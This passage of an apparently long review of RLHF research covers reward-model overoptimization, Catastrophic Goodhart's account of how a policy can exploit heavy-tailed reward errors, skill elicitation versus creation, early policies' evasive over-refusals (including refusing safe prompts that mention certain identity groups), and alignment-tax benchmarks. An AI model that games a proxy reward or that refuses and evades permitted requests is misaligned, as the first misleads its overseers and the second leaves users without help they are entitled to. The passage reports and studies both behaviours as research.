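where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is only half of what the straight line αd would predict. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. With larger proxy models, β was smaller, so the decline was slower.

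The proxy's score grew roughly linearly with √KL at high KL, as in Bai and colleagues' runs. But the relationship was curved early in training, and a straight-line fit predicted later scores poorly. A linear relationship is therefore only approximate, even for the score that training maximizes.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given KL. It had an effect like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If α and β stay the same, covering the distance d in k rounds instead of one adds βd·log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' simulation, which leveled off after about three rounds.

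True quality can also peak and fall without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 judge the policies' summaries. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in √KL fitted them about equally well.

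Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the useful amount of KL to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and a policy learns about them from M comparisons. The gain in true reward is at most

σ√( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once KL exceeds the logarithm, moving further brings no guaranteed benefit. With 140,000 comparisons, about the size of Bai and colleagues' static data, and p = 1, the logarithm is 12.5. Doubling the data adds only 0.7. These numbers don't carry over directly to PPO, which uses more KL for the same gain, and a real preference model can generalize from one response to similar ones.

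In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the highest true reward grew about as slowly as Aouad and colleagues predicted. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The experiments therefore support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train policies with PPO.

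How badly a policy can exploit errors in the score depends on how common extreme errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed (very large errors are not exponentially rare), a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL and no gain in quality.

Suppose one response in a million gets a score of 1,000 by mistake. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, at a KL of only 0.08. If scores were normally distributed with σ = 1, the same gain would take a KL of 50. A heavy-tailed distribution also includes rarer responses with even larger errors, which allow the same gain at an even lower KL. A KL penalty therefore gives little protection against such errors. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality,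 and quality has no upper limit, true quality keeps rising as the penalty is weakened.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores close to a normal distribution, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Near-normal scores also make the Gaussian account of the √KL line more plausible. But light tails alone don't make training safe, because the theorem that offers reassurance also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this condition seems to fail in practice.

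### Teaching new skills or selecting existing behavior

Bai and colleagues also asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or focuses it on a subset of those it already has. They called the question "perhaps ill-defined" but suggested that training could be counted as focusing the model on existing skills for as long as the reward stays linear in √KL.

The examples above show why this test doesn't work. The right-or-wrong policy leaves the line once it is always correct, although it has only selected answers that the starting model already gave 10% of the time. The Gaussian policy never leaves the line, even at a KL of 18, where its average response is as good as one the starting model would produce about once in a billion attempts. Mathematically this is still selection, but in practice nobody could have obtained such a response by sampling.

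Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can practically produce with a finite budget. Making behaviors already within that budget more likely counts as elicitation, and bringing new ones within reach counts as creation. The classification therefore depends on the budget, but researchers can test it.

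Most recent tests involve reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers. They often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, summarizes the evidence on both sides. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better on the first attempt, but that their base models often caught up when given many attempts, which suggests selection. Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions but not their combinations, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach the combinations.

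The dispute continued through 2026. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the gains to changes in the model's output distribution, with no change in its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model failed to solve became solvable during training. It also argues that overtraining lowers pass@256 whether or not a model has learned anything new, so a drop in pass@256 isn't evidence against new skills.

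Qu argues that the answer depends on the base model. In small experiments on synthetic tasks, some models could perform every step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps, these models could produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

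There is less evidence about training on human preferences, where no program can check the answer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, switched off individual components of language models to measure whether each one supported or opposed a preferred behavior. DPO substantially changed these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, though some persisted. These results are consistent with selection, but the experiments focused on behaviors the models could already produce, so they were unlikely to reveal new skills.

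## What training did to helpfulness, harmlessness and general ability

Workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the two judgments often favor different responses. If a user asks how to rob a bank, a response that gives a plan is both more helpful and more harmful than one that declines. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from none to all in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below the 50% expected by chance on the other, so they had learned to prefer the wrong response.

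Training on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data largely solved this problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mix. In a related test, the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their usual weight in training. This cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that a preference model may first classify a request as ordinary or harmful and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models would do this more reliably.

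### Why early policies refused so much

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness caused more trouble during reinforcement learning. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When the researchers separated the scores by prompt type, the policy's responses to red-team prompts scored near the top of the range in the harmlessness data, while its responses to helpfulness prompts scored within the ordinary range. They concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness.

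Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to how easy refusal is to learn, since a policy that can recognize a harmful request can score very well by saying that it can't answer. The data after the first turn also rarely included a sophisticated response to a harmful request, because red-teaming workers picked the more harmful response. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

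In early trials, the researchers asked workers to pick the less harmful response while trying to provoke harm, but this confused workers and led to errors. The researchers reduced the policies' tendency to be overcautious by training them on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The helpful-and-harmless policy was much harder to exploit than one trained only for helpfulness, though workers who judged helpfulness alone preferred the helpful-only policy.

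Some of the old behavior remained. For each of a set of sensitive questions, the researchers generated 17 responses and published the one the preference model ranked in the middle. When a user asked what to do about not wanting to live anymore, the published response was that the model didn't understand the question.

### Later work on refusals

Anthropic returned to the problem in December 2022 with *Constitutional AI*, which attributes it mainly to workers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests. The new method used a model's judgments about harm instead of people's. A helpful-only model answered harmful prompts, criticized its answers using written principles, and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions and had another model compare pairs of its responses against the principles. They then trained the preference model on these comparisons and on human comparisons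 for helpfulness.

The resulting policy was "virtually never evasive", and workers rated it more harmless than the RLHF policies. But the researchers now told workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless, while the helpful-and-harmless RLHF policy had learned from choices made without that instruction. Part of the measured advantage therefore comes from the new instruction. Overtraining also produced new stock phrases. Asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the model ended one response by assuring the user that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

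The 2024 audit *Beyond the Safety Bundle* reviewed about 4,200 conversations from the original harmlessness data, each ending in the response that counted as less harmful. The model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8% of them. In another 44.5%, the response was harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful, but less so than the alternative. This supports Anthropic's account that the data lacked good examples. It may also explain why the final model sometimes claimed not to understand distressing questions, since training had rewarded such replies.

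The auditors then used DPO to train three older models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which had not undergone extensive safety training. After training on the helpfulness data alone, the models refused almost nothing. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned "African American" and 88% of those that mentioned "Hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

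One likely cause is that some groups appear more often in red-team prompts, so a model can learn to associate their names with harm. Removing all comparisons whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts to 23%, but also lowered its refusals of unsafe prompts to 49%. The auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so these figures include confused replies that contain such phrases. The disparities may be smaller in large models, which handled the mixed data better in Anthropic's experiments.

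Bai and colleagues also tried detecting harmful requests without training the policy to refuse them. They recorded a model's internal activations on helpfulness prompts, then measured how far a new prompt's activations were from these. With no harmful examples, the best detector ranked a random red-team prompt as more distant than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94%.

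However, the audit found that the two sets of prompts share almost no topics. Helpfulness prompts are often about cooking, history or holidays, while red-team prompts are often about digital piracy or alcohol. The detector may have been responding partly to unfamiliar subjects, in which case it would also block innocent questions about them.

### The comparison with professional writers

Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. They then had their final policies answer the same prompts and asked crowdworkers to rank the responses. Workers preferred the helpful-and-harmless policy to the writers 56% of the time, and the helpful-only policy 51% of the time. A 56% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 42 Elo points, or about a quarter of a point in preference model score.

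The researchers advise caution because many of the writers' prompts were what they call "softball questions", and they doubt that anyone would get much practical value from such conversations. The procedure also favored the models. For each prompt, the researchers used the middle-ranked of 17 responses, which excluded the worst ones that a user would sometimes see. The judges came from the same workforce whose choices had trained the policies, and they seldom checked facts. In one example, the model's etymology of the word "gaol" contained mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. Anthropic's researchers got the model to insist that five is greater than seven by asking harder questions.

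### Standard benchmarks

An alignment tax is a loss of general ability caused by training a model to be helpful and harmless. For large models, Bai and colleagues report "essentially no cost" and often a gain, which they call an alignment bonus. They used seven benchmarks:

- MMLU has exam questions on many subjects.
- ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA have science questions.
- HellaSwag asks how a short description continues.
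- Lambada asks for the last word of a passage.
- TriviaQA tests recall of facts.

Bai et al. tested the models zero-shot, with only the question, and few-shot, with a few solved examples before the question. Small models became less capable after RLHF training. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on every zero-shot test except TriviaQA, and did about as well on the few-shot tests as they had before the training.

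The trained model's lead in zero-shot tests disappeared in few-shot tests, where solved examples show a raw model what kind of answer to give. Training therefore probably made the model better at recognizing what a question called for, without adding much knowledge. TriviaQA, the exception, fits this explanation because it depends heavily on recall.

Results on code were similar. The researchers applied their usual RLHF training, which included almost no code, to models already trained on Python. They tested these models on HumanEval, where a model completes short Python functions and a program runs the result. Small models got worse, but the 52-billion-parameter model improved modestly, whether it had one attempt per problem or 100. A prompt with a few sample conversations, including coding examples, helped the same model without RLHF slightly more. RLHF gave no advantage when the prompt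 contained buggy code, although a helpful assistant should still try to write correct code.

The researchers tested whether a preference model could learn to judge both summaries and conversations. Large preference models trained on both kinds of comparison did as well on each kind as models trained on that kind alone, so the two kinds of judgment are compatible. The researchers didn't test whether a policy could learn both to summarize and to converse.

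### Honesty and bias

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. RLHF improved large models' scores, and the gains grew with model size. Bai and colleagues argue that a truly helpful model should do as well with no examples in its prompt as a raw model does with many. By this standard, training closed slightly less than half of the gap on TruthfulQA. They credit the improvement to telling workers that lying isn't helpful, but don't expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest.

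The evidence on bias is harder to interpret. RLHF made the models write more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but this doesn't show that the differences between groups shrank. On BBQ-Lite, a test of social bias, even the raw models seemed nearly unbiased, but the researchers suspected a limitation of the test and drew no conclusion.

Bai et al. measured gender bias by how much the probability of each of 76 occupations changed depending on whether a sentence mentioned a man or a woman. The trained model's biases closely tracked those of the context-distilled model it started from. Its overall bias score was higher, mostly because RLHF makes a model's likely answers even more likely. Lowering the starting model's temperature from 1 to about 0.6 has the same effect and gave similar scores. The score is roughly proportional to one divided by the temperature, so this change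 alone would raise it by about two-thirds.

### Was there really no cost?

The claim of "essentially no cost" depends partly on the baseline. The benchmark results compare trained models with raw ones, but prompting a raw model is another option, and it worked slightly better than RLHF on HumanEval. Outside the main benchmarks, training made the Python models worse at predicting the text of Stack Overflow answers, although they became better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones.

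The contrast between small and large models is also uncertain. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers listed the options in the prompt, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. This may have exaggerated the effect of size, but it can't explain the large models' gain on Lambada, which has no options to list. Some of the small models' losses may also have come from training data that didn't suit them, since nearly all the human feedback was on responses from 52-billion-parameter models.

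OpenAI's InstructGPT project did find regressions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes one version trained with ordinary PPO and another, called PPO-ptx, that also trained on pretraining text. The second version maximizes

average reward + γ · average of log π(x)

where x is a piece of pretraining text and γ sets how much predicting it counts. As *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, the added term was meant to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

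OpenAI's largest models were bigger than Anthropic's, so size alone may not prevent an alignment tax. But OpenAI also trained its models on human-written demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and Anthropic did not, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Measurements from 2026

A study from August 2026 measured the tax using Anthropic's dataset. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. They tested general knowledge, science, code, school mathematics (GSM8K) and the ability to follow precise instructions (IFEval). Training on all of the roughly 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in their version of the data changed the scores as follows:

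| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8 | 66.2 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 70.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.6 | 81.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 62.8 | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Average | 76.9 | 71.5 | 81.5 | 79.2 |

Training on the harmlessness comparisons instead cost Llama 5.4 points on average and Qwen 1.5.

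Instruction following fell the most in both models, whereas Anthropic had attributed its code model's gains to better instruction following. The models' different starting points probably explain the discrepancy. Anthropic started from models with little training in following instructions, while Llama and Qwen had already had a lot, and DPO then pushed them toward responses written by weaker models from 2022. Kim and colleagues also made three passes over a fixed set of responses, while PPO trains on responses that the policy has just written. Their study therefore measures how much performance newer models lose when trained on the dataset, and doesn't replicate the 2022 experiment.

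Much of that loss was avoidable. When Kim and colleagues used only a carefully chosen 5% of the helpfulness comparisons, Llama lost 0.9 points and Qwen 0.4, and both models predicted workers' choices at least as well as after training on all the data. With a random 5%, they lost 2.1 and 1.1 points, so both using fewer comparisons and choosing them carefully helped.

One sign that a pair was risky to train on was that the starting model already found one response much more probable than the other. The researchers divided the dataset into fifths by this measure and trained Llama separately on each. Training on the riskiest fifth lowered performance by 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 for the safest, and also improved predictions of workers' choices less.

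*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes OpenAI's remedy, mixing in general data, as standard practice and compares it with a method that steers training updates away from directions important for general ability. The experiments use the same Llama and Qwen models.

*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text, training on fixed preferences improved safety less as the models became more capable, and it reduced safety in Qwen3-VL. Punctuation made up 56% of the tokens whose probabilities changed most in that model, which suggests that training had mainly affected formatting. This result concerns safety and provides little evidence about general ability.

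The measurements on Llama and Qwen don't show whether alignment training still reduces general ability in larger models, because Bai and colleagues also found this loss, called an alignment tax, in models below about 10 billion parameters. The results also may not apply to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, because neither of the models measured is one.
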